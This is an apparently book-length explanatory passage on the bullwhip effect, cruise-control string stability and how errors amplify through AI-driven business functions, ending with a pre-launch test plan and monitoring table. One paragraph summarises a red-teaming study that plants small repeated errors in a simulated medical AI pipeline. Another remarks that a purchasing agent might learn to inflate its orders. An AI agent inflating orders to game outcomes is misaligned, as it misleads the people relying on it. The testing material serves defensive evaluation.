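Two equally accurate forecasts can affect orders differently. Chen and colleagues compared the moving average with exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent weeks count most, after setting both methods to have the same forecast error variance. With a lead time of L = 2 weeks and a moving average over p = 5 weeks, the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 2.87 with exponential smoothing and 2.12 with the moving average. An accuracy report would not show this difference. Orders become even more variable if the retailer looks for a trend in demand that has none.

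Simchi-Levi's lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, draw the general lesson that more complicated forecasting techniques bring a greater increase. The comparison doesn't support a claim that broad, because it covers only simple formulas applied to past sales. It tells us little about a neural network that also uses data on holidays and prices, though it does show that accuracy alone can't rule the problem out.

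### Three stages in a row

Suppose the store orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory, each with L = 2 and a five-week average. If each business sees only the orders it receives, the minimum ratios multiply, so the variance of the distributor's orders is at least 2.12 × 2.12 × 2.12 = 9.53 times the variance of customer demand. If all three use the same forecast of actual customer demand, their lead times add up instead, and the formula with L = 6 gives a minimum ratio of 6.28.

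Sharing the data therefore helps, but most of the growth remains even when everyone has the same information and follows the same rule. Comparing 9.53 with 6.28 understates the benefit because 9.53 is only a lower bound. Tracing each order through the three stages gives an exact ratio of 13.5 without shared data. The wholesaler receives a surge and then, five weeks later, a dip. The surge drops out of its average just as the dip enters, so the wholesaler cuts its target when incoming orders are already low.

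For the tomatoes, the distributor would order 237 cases in week 1 and −18 in week 6, a negative order that relies on the assumption of free returns. With shared data, it would order 210 cases in week 1 and 40 in week 6. Serving many stores doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found the same minimum ratio for the combined orders of several retailers as for the orders of one.

Real demand is seldom independent from week to week. In *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003) used a method from control engineering that doesn't assume independence. They modelled demand as a smooth wave and calculated the size of the resulting wave in orders. When the ordering rule used exponential smoothing, the wave in orders was larger than the wave in demand at every frequency, from slow swings to changes every other period. Any demand history is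 a sum of such waves, so the rule amplifies every demand pattern.

They also ran 30 real demand histories from a consumer goods maker through the rule, using three forecasting methods. In all 90 combinations, orders varied more than demand, with a variance 1.6 to 6.1 times as large. For exponential smoothing, the ratios predicted from the waves differed from the simulated ones by 0.3% on average.

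Order-up-to rules need not amplify changes in demand when the forecast is perfect, so Dejonckheere and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that these rules amplify whatever the forecasting method. If the software knew future sales exactly, it could set the target to the next two weeks' demand. Each week, the target would lose the nearest week and gain a new one, so the order would equal what customers will buy two weeks later. The store would order 150 cases of tomatoes two weeks before customers bought them and 100 in every other week, with no amplification.

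The proof covers standard methods, which detect a change only after it appears in the sales record. It applies to an AI forecast to the extent that the forecast works the same way. A model given the dates of next month's promotions can anticipate some changes, though no model has perfect foresight.

### Sensible causes and human mistakes

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies four causes of the bullwhip effect, one of which is revising forecasts.

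Companies save up their orders because each order costs money to process and full lorries are cheaper. At Procter & Gamble, processing each customer invoice cost between $35 and $75. Executives there coined the word "bullwhip" for the erratic orders they saw despite steady sales of nappies. A supplier whose customers all order at the end of the month gets a spike in orders and then none for weeks.

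A manufacturer's discounts have a similar effect, because customers stock up and then buy nothing until they have used up the surplus. The last cause is rationing. If a supplier short of goods ships everyone half of what they ordered, it makes sense for customers to order double. When Hewlett-Packard rationed one of its LaserJet printers, it could not tell which orders were real. After it lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

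All of this can happen in software. A program that sends its orders once a week is saving them up, and a purchasing agent that learns from past deliveries could easily start inflating its orders because that works.

Lee and colleagues stress that each of these behaviours is rational for the company concerned, and they recommend changing how the chain works rather than how people decide. Other researchers found many faults in how people decide, and most of their evidence comes from a board game.

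In the beer game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next, and both orders and beer take weeks to move. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game. That single step is the only outside disturbance. (Researchers have since had AI agents play the game too.)

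Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, out of four dozen games, after discarding those with serious bookkeeping errors. A 1987 working paper with the same title gives the details. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used no more information than the players had. Customer demand rose by four cases, but factory orders rose by 28, to an average peak of 32 cases. The peak reached the factory around week 20, fifteen weeks after the only change in demand.

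To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders, which explained about 70% of the variation on average. One number in the formula measured how much of the beer already on order the player took into account, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players scored above two thirds. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

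Software can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a store is 60 cases short of its target, deliveries take three weeks, and the ordering software orders the missing cases every week without counting those already on the way. It orders 60 extra cases three times before the first batch arrives. By week 5, the shortage has become a surplus of 120. The software then cuts its orders, again for too long, and by week 10 the store is 240 cases short. If the software had counted the cases on the way, it would have ordered the 60 cases only once.

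The delay makes the swings grow. If deliveries took one week, the careless rule would close the gap with the first order. When deliveries take three weeks, the swings grow whenever the store orders more than about 62% of the gap each week.

Two of Sterman's factory players treated beer on order differently. The Grizzly team's player ignored it and ordered 65% of the gap each week. The distributor's orders had risen to only 20 cases, but the factory's reached 50, and its stock later climbed to 69. The Suds team's player faced a harder test because the distributor's orders peaked at 50. This player counted all the beer on order and corrected 35% of the gap each week, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

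After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most of those who hadn't seen the actual orders drew a large rise followed by a collapse. They blamed customers for swings the teams had created, and many thought a better forecast would have prevented them. Sterman argues that even with a perfect forecast, a manager who ignores goods already on order would still order too much. Anyone investigating erratic orders in an automated system could make the same mistake and spend months improving a forecast that isn't the cause.

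Sterman doubts that real managers forget what they have ordered. In an economy, the more likely problem is that nobody can see everyone else's orders. The equivalent inside a company would be two programs that each order stock to fill the same gap without reading the other's orders.

### What company records show

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, looked for the bullwhip effect in the accounts of 4,689 listed US companies from 1974 to 2008. In about two thirds of them, purchases varied more than sales. The average excess was 15.8% of the variability in demand, and the median was 6.7%. Companies differed greatly, so one firm's figure is a poor guide to another's. The average was a third lower from 1995 onward than in the first two decades.

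Bray and Mendelson attribute 30% of the effect to demand changes that companies could foresee more than nine months ahead. Because companies already amplify changes they know about, an AI model that gave earlier warning would probably not remove the effect by itself.

An excess of 15.8% is also far below the 112% in the tomato example. Companies' orders may well swing less than the order-up-to rule would make them, but Bray and Mendelson had only quarterly figures, in which much of the swing would not show anyway. In weeks 1 to 6, the grocer's customers bought 650 cases of tomatoes and the grocer ordered 650. If all six weeks fell in the same quarter, the quarterly totals would show no swing.

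Researchers have long disagreed about this kind of measurement. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) studied whole US industries and found the effect among wholesalers, but generally not in retail or in most manufacturing. According to Bray and Mendelson's summary of the study, 61 of 75 industries amplified variation in demand when the researchers removed seasonal variation, but only 39 did when they left it in. For example, a toy maker that sells mostly in December may produce steadily all year, so its production varies less than its sales even if it overreacts to an unexpected change in demand in March.

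A factory deciding how much capacity to build needs the figure that includes seasonal variation, since it has to cope with the seasons, but removing that variation makes it easier to see whether a function overreacts to news. When Bray and Mendelson averaged their companies by industry, 30 of 31 industries showed amplification with seasonal variation removed and 26 with it included, so the gap between the two studies comes partly from adding companies together. Cachon and colleagues had acknowledged that firms might show the effect even where their industry did not.

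Adding products together also hides amplification. If a store sells 100 cases a week of each of two products, but orders 200 of one and 200 of the other in alternate weeks, its total order stays at 200 cases a week. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* found that combining products, locations or weeks concealed the effect in weekly orders and sales from three of a manufacturer's product categories. A grocer checking whether its ordering software makes orders vary more than sales therefore needs to look at single products in single weeks, which is the level at which the software sets orders.

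For a separate reason, the growth may not multiply from stage to stage as it does in the three-stage formula. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Networks* reports that most firms' orders vary more than their sales, yet the variability of the total demand reaching their suppliers does not grow to match. The paper attributes this to suppliers gaining and losing customers, which can smooth the total. A warehouse that serves one grocer, with every order calculated from one forecast, has much less of this protection than a supplier with hundreds of customers.

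### String stability

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's relative speed, then adjusts its own car's speed to keep a set gap. In a line of such cars, each reacts to the one ahead after a short delay, much as a wholesaler reacts to a store's orders. The line is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. To test for this, an engineer varies the lead car's speed in a smooth wave and divides the size of the follower's speed wave by the size of the leader's. For string stability, this ratio must not exceed 1 at any frequency. If each follower has a ratio of 1.1 at one frequency, a wave of that frequency grows to about 2.6 times its original size after ten followers.

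Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, tested a 2015 electric luxury saloon on the road. A lead car drove nine speed patterns, some steady and some with sudden slowdowns, while the saloon followed on its shortest and then its longest gap setting. The researchers recorded both cars by satellite positioning. They could not inspect the manufacturer's software, so they fitted a simple formula to the saloon's behaviour and calculated its response at every frequency.

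The car was string unstable at both gap settings because it amplified slow fluctuations, though it damped quick ones. At the short gap, waves with periods longer than about 18 seconds grew, and those of about 31 seconds grew most, by about 15% per car. At the long gap, only waves longer than about 53 seconds grew, by at most 4.5% per car.

They then simulated a line of these cars behind a leader that braked suddenly. With the long gap, the disturbance shrank over the first 15 cars, but in lines of more than 30 it began to grow again and eventually exceeded its original size.

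A disturbance can shrink over the first cars in a line and still grow large further back, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a disturbance of 100 consists of a quick part of 90, which shrinks by 20% at each car, and a slow part of 10, which grows by 4.5% at each car. After 15 cars, about 3 of the quick part and 19 of the slow part remain, a total of about 22, so the line seems to be working well. After 60 cars, the quick part has gone and the slow part has reached 140. This system would have passed a test on a short line, or a short test on a line of any length.

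In a larger study, *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They again used a lead car, a follower and a fitted formula, which now included a sensor delay. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

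A test of the calculation used seven cars of one model behind a computer-controlled leader, with their cruise control set to the shortest following gap. When the leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each car braked harder than the one in front. The last slowed by 25 mph and fell below its cruise control's 25 mph minimum, so the driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, or about 23% per car.

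The fitted formula correctly predicted instability but underestimated its extent. In the simulation, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, and its cruise control would have stayed on. The formula also fitted some cars badly. One was a hybrid that braked sharply but accelerated gently, which a formula with a single gain for both could not reproduce. The gain of a pricing program that cuts prices overnight but raises them over a month would be hard to estimate for the same reason.

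Human drivers also amplify disturbances, so neither study shows that cruise control makes traffic worse. Gunter and colleagues caution that the systems they tested might still do better than people.

Later road tests mostly gave similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews several. In a 2021 experiment, two cars with adaptive cruise control followed a human driver and were string unstable, meaning that changes in speed grew as they passed from car to car. In another test, three such cars drove between two human drivers and worsened both stability and energy use. A third team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads but struggled to keep them together because other drivers kept cutting in. One of the largest experiments, part of the CIRCLES project, put 100 vehicles with automated speed control on the road to measure their effect on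 traffic flow.

Better designs can keep disturbances from growing, for example by leaving a longer time gap between cars. In simulations of a controller for electric cars, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances grew along the line of cars with a gap of 0.2 seconds but not with gaps above 0.4 seconds. However, longer gaps mean that fewer cars fit on the road.

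Another remedy is to give each car more information. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a line of four vehicles in which cars respond to the two ahead instead of just one. The design met the criterion for string stability, and the paper reports a simulation followed by a practical experiment. This resembles giving a wholesaler the store's sales data. However, the saloon on its long gap would also have looked fine in a line of only four vehicles.

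### What carries over to AI-driven functions

Under the order-up-to rule, an order equals the latest demand plus the change in the target, whether the target comes from a five-week average or a neural network. Revisions to an AI forecast therefore affect orders separately from the forecast's accuracy. Suppose customers buy exactly 100 cases every week, L is 6, and each week's forecast contains a fresh random error of about 5 cases. Most forecasting teams would be pleased with an average error of 5%, but the software multiplies each error by 6 and reverses it a week later, so orders typically miss demand by about 42 cases.

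The danger of ignoring corrections already under way also applies beyond stock. A rota program that requests ten extra workers from an agency every morning, when the agency needs three days to send them, will end up with thirty. An operator can check for this by finding out whether each function's inputs include the actions it has started but not finished.

These ratios don't carry over to AI forecasts. The figure of 2.12, for example, applies to a five-week average with independent demand. An AI forecast may respond more to one busy week than that average does, or less if the model accounts for a bank holiday. It can also change when sales have not, for instance because a weather feed failed, so its gain has to be measured.

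The test for string stability assumes that a function responds in proportion to its input and in the same way every time. Pack sizes and price thresholds break the first assumption, and AI agents that give different answers to the same request break the second. The simplest version also assumes that every car is the same. Business functions differ, but an engineer can account for this by multiplying their separate responses at each frequency. If ordering multiplies the size of a monthly wave by 1.4 and the next function multiplies it by 0.6, the wave shrinks to 0.84 of its original size. This method works only while the influence runs one way. The last car in a line cannot affect the leader, but a markdown can affect the next forecast, and then the calculation has to include the loop.

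In a line of cars, a disturbance starts at the front and each car has a chance to damp it. The biggest difference when one AI model feeds every function is that its error enters all of them at once. In the three-stage example with L = 2, if all three stages use one shared forecast that is 10 cases too high for a week, the store orders 20 cases too many. The wholesaler passes those on and adds 20 of its own. The distributor adds another 20, so its order to the factory is 60 cases too high. If only the store's forecast were wrong and the others forecast from the orders they received, the excess in the factory order would be 39 cases. If the others instead had the customer data and their own accurate models, it would be 20.

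Separate models would also make errors. If each of the three typically missed by 10 cases, independently of the others, the distributor's order would typically be off by about 35 cases, well below 60. Chen and colleagues argue convincingly for sharing data on customer demand, but their argument doesn't extend to sharing one model's errors.

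## Testing the whole system before it goes live

Most of the gains in an AI-driven system have to come from measurement, and the safest time to measure them is before the software can order real bread. Testing each part separately is not enough. *Augur*, a system that uses language models to rehearse how people would react to a new product or policy, ends by recommending one of five verdicts. When researchers ran all five of its stages on fifty documents, as *Augur* (2026) reports, it recommended mitigating the plan in 62–80% of cases, although that was the right verdict in only 20%. Giving each stage the model best suited to it produced the worst result, with 14% of verdicts correct. Guessing would get 20%. (On fifty documents that is seven right answers instead of ten, which could be bad luck, but the lean towards mitigation is too strong for that.)

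An operator can test a whole system by planting a known error, repeating identical runs, and simulating the system with and without its feedback loops.

### Planting a known error

Testers introduce faults deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. A grocer's forecast may not go wrong for a long time, and when it does, the grocer may not know how large the error was. Many faults are also too dangerous, or too dependent on timing, to wait for in a live system, a point *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes about messages between AI agents.

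The grocer runs every function on a recorded week and saves all the inputs and outputs as the reference run. The grocer then plants an error by raising the forecast 10%, reruns the week with the same settings, and subtracts the reference results from the new ones. The reference run doesn't have to be correct. If the rota has ten workers too many in the reference run and twenty too many with the planted error, the error added ten workers.

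Some pairs should have no planted error. With fixed-rule software, the two runs in such a pair should match exactly, and a difference means that something else changed between them, such as a live weather feed. AI agents may differ a little anyway, and these pairs show how big an effect must be to stand out from that variation. In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) tested a company's chat assistant with 3,183 pairs of runs. Some of these pairs ended up without an error because the planted value sometimes matched the value already there.

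Yu and colleagues, whose table of gains appeared earlier, used paired runs to compare errors in text shared by all the language-model agents with errors in a single agent's input. They arranged the agents in six ways: working in sequence, voting in parallel, debating, reporting up a hierarchy, revising over several rounds of feedback, and exchanging messages in a mesh. They tested each arrangement with three Qwen models on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each error was a small factual edit, such as a changed name, date or quantity.

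The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but an error in the shared text still lowered its accuracy by 21–33 percentage points, depending on the arrangement. On average across the three models, a shared error lowered accuracy by 16–27 points, compared with only about 2–4 points for an error in one agent's input.

The arrangement also made a large difference that ordinary testing would have missed. With one of the smaller models, the mesh answered 38% of questions correctly and the feedback arrangement 34%. After a shared error, the mesh fell to 8% and the feedback arrangement only to 28%.

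These agents only answered questions. A wrong answer didn't affect any stock or the next question, so the percentages don't carry over to a grocer. The contrast between shared and single errors probably does, because agents can correct one another only if at least one of them has the correct information.

Planting every error in every arrangement takes time, so Yu and colleagues also tried predicting how strongly the whole system would respond on new questions. They based the predictions on the agents' measured gains, combined in a matrix as described earlier, and then ranked the test conditions by predicted and by measured response. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, averaged 0.84. It averaged 0.47 for a direct regression, which relates the planted error to the final answer without using any of the steps in between.

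The shortcut was much less helpful for predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22–0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25–0.26 for the direct regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, the predicted rankings were good for both DNA and photosynthesis (0.93 and 0.82), but the average error in size was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. A grocer could use a calculation like this to decide which function to examine first, but not to estimate how much bread will go to waste.

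There is also some doubt about the 0.84, because the language model that scored how much each message had changed was, in this part of the study, told about the planted error and instructed to ignore it. A scorer without that information might have given less tidy results. The grocer can avoid this problem by counting cases and workers.

Yu and colleagues chose 100 measurements per agent. That cut the uncertainty in an agent's average gain to about a fifth of its level with five measurements, and another 50 measurements reduced it only slightly. Any average behaves roughly this way, since twenty times as much data cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about 4.5. A sensible starting point for a business is therefore also 100 pairs per function.

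But the average gain can hide the dangerous cases. On two links in one of the systems that Nilayam and Nayak tested, the average was close to 1, the value at which a change keeps its original size, yet 52–65% of changes shrank and 12–23% grew by more than half, the largest about sevenfold. One cause was that changing a single word in a search query could bring back different documents. Pack sizes have a similar effect on store orders, because a small change in the quantity needed can add a whole pack. The tester should look at the worst pairs as well as the average.

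A system can also pass a test because the error never reached a function it could affect. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, examines this problem with planted false statements. An agent can notice that a statement is false only if it comes across evidence against it, which depends on the tools it uses afterward. Similarly, if the grocer plants an error in the forecast for a product that the store has stopped ordering, nothing will happen. The saved inputs show whether the error reached each function. If it didn't reach a function, the run is not evidence that the function copes well.

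Paired runs also let staff practise tracing an error to its source. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent and tried to identify it from the results. Picking the agent whose output had changed most worked 43% of the time. Subtracting the part of each change that came from earlier agents raised this to 77%. In the grocery example, someone looking for the biggest change would blame the ordering software, whose orders were 20% too high, instead of the forecast, which was 10% too high.

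### Repeating identical runs

Software that follows fixed rules always gives the same output for the same input, so one test run per case is enough. Functions that use AI agents need more than one run per case because their output can vary. Nilayam and Nayak got different outputs from identical requests even with the least random settings available.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such differences in a supply chain. AI agents played the beer game, the four-player ordering exercise described earlier, for 25 weeks. Each model played 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions.

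| Model | Average total cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

(The paper's text gives 46% for Llama, but the mean and standard deviation in its table work out at 52%.)

The averages are good, and with the best set-up, Qwen-3 4B cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of university students. But a grocer who tried GPT-5 mini once or twice could easily have missed its worst run, which cost more than twice its average.

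Long and colleagues call the pattern behind these costs agent bullwhip. They measure it by calculating the variance, across the 30 runs, of the order that one business places in one week. This variance is written σ²(k, t), where k is the business's position in the chain, counted from the retailer towards the factory, and t is the week. Agent bullwhip occurs across stages when σ²(k, t) is greater than σ²(k − 1, t), for example when the wholesaler's order for week 15 varies more between runs than the retailer's does. It occurs over time when σ²(k, t + 1) is greater than σ²(k, t), meaning that one business's orders vary more between runs than they did the week before.

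The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured between weeks of the same run, so a system can have it without amplifying differences between runs, or the reverse. The order-up-to rule for tinned tomatoes amplified a busy week, but would have done so identically in all 30 runs.

With Qwen-3 4B, the variance grew both over the course of the game and toward the factory. The retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal. Anyone who tested only the retailer's agent would have called it reliable. To rule out changes in demand as the cause, Long and colleagues also ran games in which customers bought four cases every week. The agents' orders still drifted apart, again more so later in the game and nearer the factory. A small unnecessary order changes the stock, which affects the next decision, and the delays carry the difference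 forward.

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and take the most popular one. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order, and neither made the orders noticeably steadier. Taking the median gave similar results. They blame the lack of a stable ordering policy, and mention repeated mistakes such as overreacting to unfilled orders. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake repeated in every sample would produce the same order in every run. Their other explanation is more convincing. Unless the vote removes almost all the variation, the rest still affects stock levels and grows from there. The vote can also produce different results from run to run when two orders are almost equally popular.

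Voting between different models has limits too. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard statements from saved web pages about chemicals, then kept each statement that a majority reported. On substances with more than one statement, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69, and the worst in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected against the worst model but did no better than the best. Voting also cannot remove an error that every voter receives from the same upstream source, as Tunctürk and colleagues note, so it is a poor defence against a bad forecast.

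Their study also shows how repeated runs can mislead. All seven of the middle model's failures came from a single substance. They had tested nine substances ten times each, so the 90 runs provided weaker evidence than tests of 90 different substances would have. When they counted substances instead of runs, they could no longer distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's. Likewise, running a system thirty times on the same week in March provides little evidence of how it will perform at Christmas.

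Even thirty independent cases without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 10%, so rarer failures may remain undetected. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 cases without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. Comparing variances over 30 runs is also imprecise, because even when two functions' orders vary equally, the runs can easily show one with nearly twice the variance of the other.

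### What made the agents steadier

Long and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered most. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, so a test should count invalid orders as well as expensive ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A current model may behave quite differently, which is a reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

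A budget cap was the simplest remedy. In the initial tests, it lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, and reduced Llama's relative spread to 37%. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. With the 22% saving, it also reports that the relative spread fell from 26% to 12% and that the worst run cost 45% less. The cap works because it blocks the huge orders that an agent places when it runs out of stock.

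In the later experiment, the cap on spending was twice total customer demand. A real grocer doesn't know future demand and might calculate the cap from the forecast. A forecast that is 10% too high would then raise the cap by 10%, just when a cap is most useful. Last year's sales would be a cruder basis for the cap but would not be affected by the forecast's error.

Sharing data helped as long as there was little of it. When a central agent told all the others what customers had bought that week, average costs fell by about 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut costs by 69% for the older GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's data alone. Data on stock and on goods already ordered helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This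 is surprising, since human players order too much largely because they ignore goods already on the way.

The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on its decisions and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Long and colleagues simulated groups of games and compared each decision with those of the same agent in the same week of the other games. Training cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost from 1,585 to 952, the relative spread of its costs from 26% to 13%, and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. The model had not simply memorised the test, because demand in training varied randomly around a fixed level, while the test used the game's usual jump from four cases to eight. However, the game's costs and delays were the same in training and in the test.

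Training a separate model for each of the four businesses, on that business's costs alone, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole chain. But in the successful version whose results they report, each agent's score also depended on its own later costs, while all four agents trained one shared model. Pooling the four roles' experience therefore seems to have mattered more than scoring the agents on the chain's total costs. Either way, a grocer whose ordering and markdown teams each train an agent on their own budget could end up with a less reliable system than before.

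### Switching loops on and off

Planting an error shows what happens to it in the system as built. To find out how much of the error's growth comes from a feedback loop, the tester has to run the system with and without that loop, which is easy in a simulation. To switch off the bread loop, the grocer plants an error in the forecast as before, but calculates the next day's forecast from the reference run's sales. The error still reaches the orders and markdowns, but the extra sales don't reach the next forecast.

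*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) applied this idea to a doctors' practice that uses AI for scheduling, documentation, coding (choosing the standard codes that describe a visit), billing and referrals. The study ran a simulation of 1,000 artificial patients 100 times and calculated an amplification factor, which is 1 when the tools' errors simply add up and higher when their combined damage is greater than the sum.

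| Simulated system | Amplification factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| Five tools, no feedback loop | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| Five tools, with a loop from referrals to scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

The errors of the documentation and coding tools partly cancelled each other out. All five tools together did about as much damage as the sum of their separate errors, and a single loop more than doubled it. The researchers had decided in advance that anything above 1.2 times the sum would matter in practice. About 61% of the harm in the full system was to patients' care, mostly treatment they should have received but did not.

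The estimate of 2.245 for the effect of a feedback loop depends heavily on assumptions. The study took several inputs from published evidence, including a 2% inflation in the billed amount of doctors' work, a shift of 8 percentage points towards codes for more complex visits, and a 28% error rate in triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). These three inputs measure errors in single tools or tasks, not the strength of the loop, which is how strongly a bad referral disturbs the next round of scheduling. The result depends directly on that strength. In the simple loop formula used for bread, a loop gain of 0.55 multiplies a lasting error by 2.2, while a gain of 0.3 would multiply it by only 1.4 and a gain of 0.7 by 3.3. The simulation may not follow that formula exactly, but its result must be similarly sensitive to the loop's strength.

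The narrow intervals don't guard against this, because they come from repeating the simulation with the same settings. They would be just as narrow if the assumed loop were twice as strong as any real one. The study is good evidence that five tools can look harmless until somebody adds a loop, but it can't show how much harm the loop would do in an actual practice.

*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a follow-up with the same simulated practice, planted errors on purpose. A 1% error repeated over 100 trips round the loop produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 from ordinary drift. A single 10% error without the loop produced 0.39, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Of the eight attacks, only the small repeated error exceeded the 1.2 threshold. These two tests differed in both the loop and the number of repeats, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed.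 The comparison does suggest that a test with one large error and no loop would miss the worst case.

A grocer can make fewer assumptions because much of the simulation can be the real software. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a study of safety stock, similarly reproduced one company's planning logic as faithfully as possible, including its production batches and regular forecast updates. The grocer can go further and run a copy of the ordering, rota and markdown programs, so that only the customers have to be simulated.

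The grocer still has to estimate how customers respond to extra markdown bread. A small trial is better for this than sales records, for the reasons given earlier. The grocer picks stores at random, puts extra bread on their markdown shelves for a few weeks, and compares their sales with those of the other stores. If the estimate is that customers buy between 0.6 and 1.0 of each extra case, the simulation should cover that whole range.

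### A test plan for the grocery chain

The plan below covers five functions that use the forecast: ordering, the warehouse rota, lorry bookings, markdowns and shelf space. The numbers are suggestions for an invented business, but the reasons for them apply elsewhere.

Before any test, the grocer writes down a loss limit for each function, based on what the business can afford. For a store that normally forecasts 100 cases of bread a day, the limit might be 50 cases ordered above normal. The grocer sets the limit first because a team that has spent a year on a system would probably justify accepting a test result of 60.

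The planted errors should make the forecast wrong by 2%, 10% and 30%, where 30% is the most that the range checks let through. Each size should be tested both too high and too low, because a shortage, unlike a surplus, hides demand from the sales record. Each of these errors should be tested for one day and for the whole simulation, which makes 12 error patterns. A thirteenth should make promotion forecasts too high and ordinary forecasts too low, so that the total looks right.

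The grocer plants each pattern in 100 combinations of store and starting date, drawn from several seasons, and adds 100 pairs with no error. With shared reference runs, this takes 1,500 runs. Another 500 runs apply the 10% error to one function at a time, to show how much of the damage comes from all five sharing it. Each run should cover several cycles of the slowest loop, which means about six simulated months if the forecasting model retrains every month.

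| Test | Runs | Results that block the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | 13 patterns in 100 cases, 100 pairs without an error, and 500 runs with the error in one function | An error of 10% or less takes any function over its limit, or its effect is still growing when the simulation ends |
| Identical runs, if any function uses an AI agent | 60 different weeks with 5 runs each, and 30 runs with constant demand | Any run exceeds a limit, or orders vary more and more between runs as the weeks go by |
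| Loops on and off | Every combination of loops, with customers' response at the low, middle and high end of its range | The combination planned for launch exceeds a limit at any point in that range |

The test uses 60 weeks, one more than the calculation requires for a failure rate of 1 in 20. If the grocer could not survive one bad week in 20, it needs the larger number. The five runs of each week show whether the agents are consistent, but they count as one case because they share the same demand.

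A 30% error may well exceed the limits. If it does, the grocer should record how long it takes to do so. With the markdown loop on and the gains used earlier, a lasting 30% error raises bread orders by 36 cases on the first day and 53 on the second. Staff would have one day to act, so a weekly review of the forecast would be too infrequent.

The grocer should also delay the launch in two cases, even when every function stays within its limit. If a planted error did not reach a function, the grocer has to plant it again where it will reach that function. If the measured effects differ clearly from those the gain matrix predicts, somebody has to find out why.

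If the bread forecast has a lasting error of 10 cases and each loop takes a day, the loop test would give these results.

| Loops switched on | Forecast error on day 10 | Extra bread ordered on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| Markdowns | 19 | 23 |
| Shelf space | 25 | 30 |
| Both | 145 | 174 |

Without either loop, the system orders 12 extra cases. Adding the separate effects of the two loops brings the total to about 41, which is within the limit of 50. But with both loops on, orders pass the limit on the fourth day and keep rising.

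The grocer can therefore launch with the markdown loop alone if the other tests find no problems. Even if customers bought every extra case on the markdown shelf, bread orders would settle 30 cases above normal. The grocer would have to delay the shelf-space software or base it on something other than the forecast.

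## Monitoring for shift and growing errors

The grocer tested the system before launch, but its gains can change later. Monitoring has to distinguish these changes from ordinary variation, and no single measurement detects all of them.

| Where | What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the forecast | Whether the mix of values has changed | Distribution shift or a broken data feed |
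| The forecast | Forecast minus sales, keeping the sign | Lasting bias |
| Each downstream function | Variance of its output divided by variance of its input | A gain that has risen |
| All functions together | How many are off in the same direction on the same day | A common-cause error |

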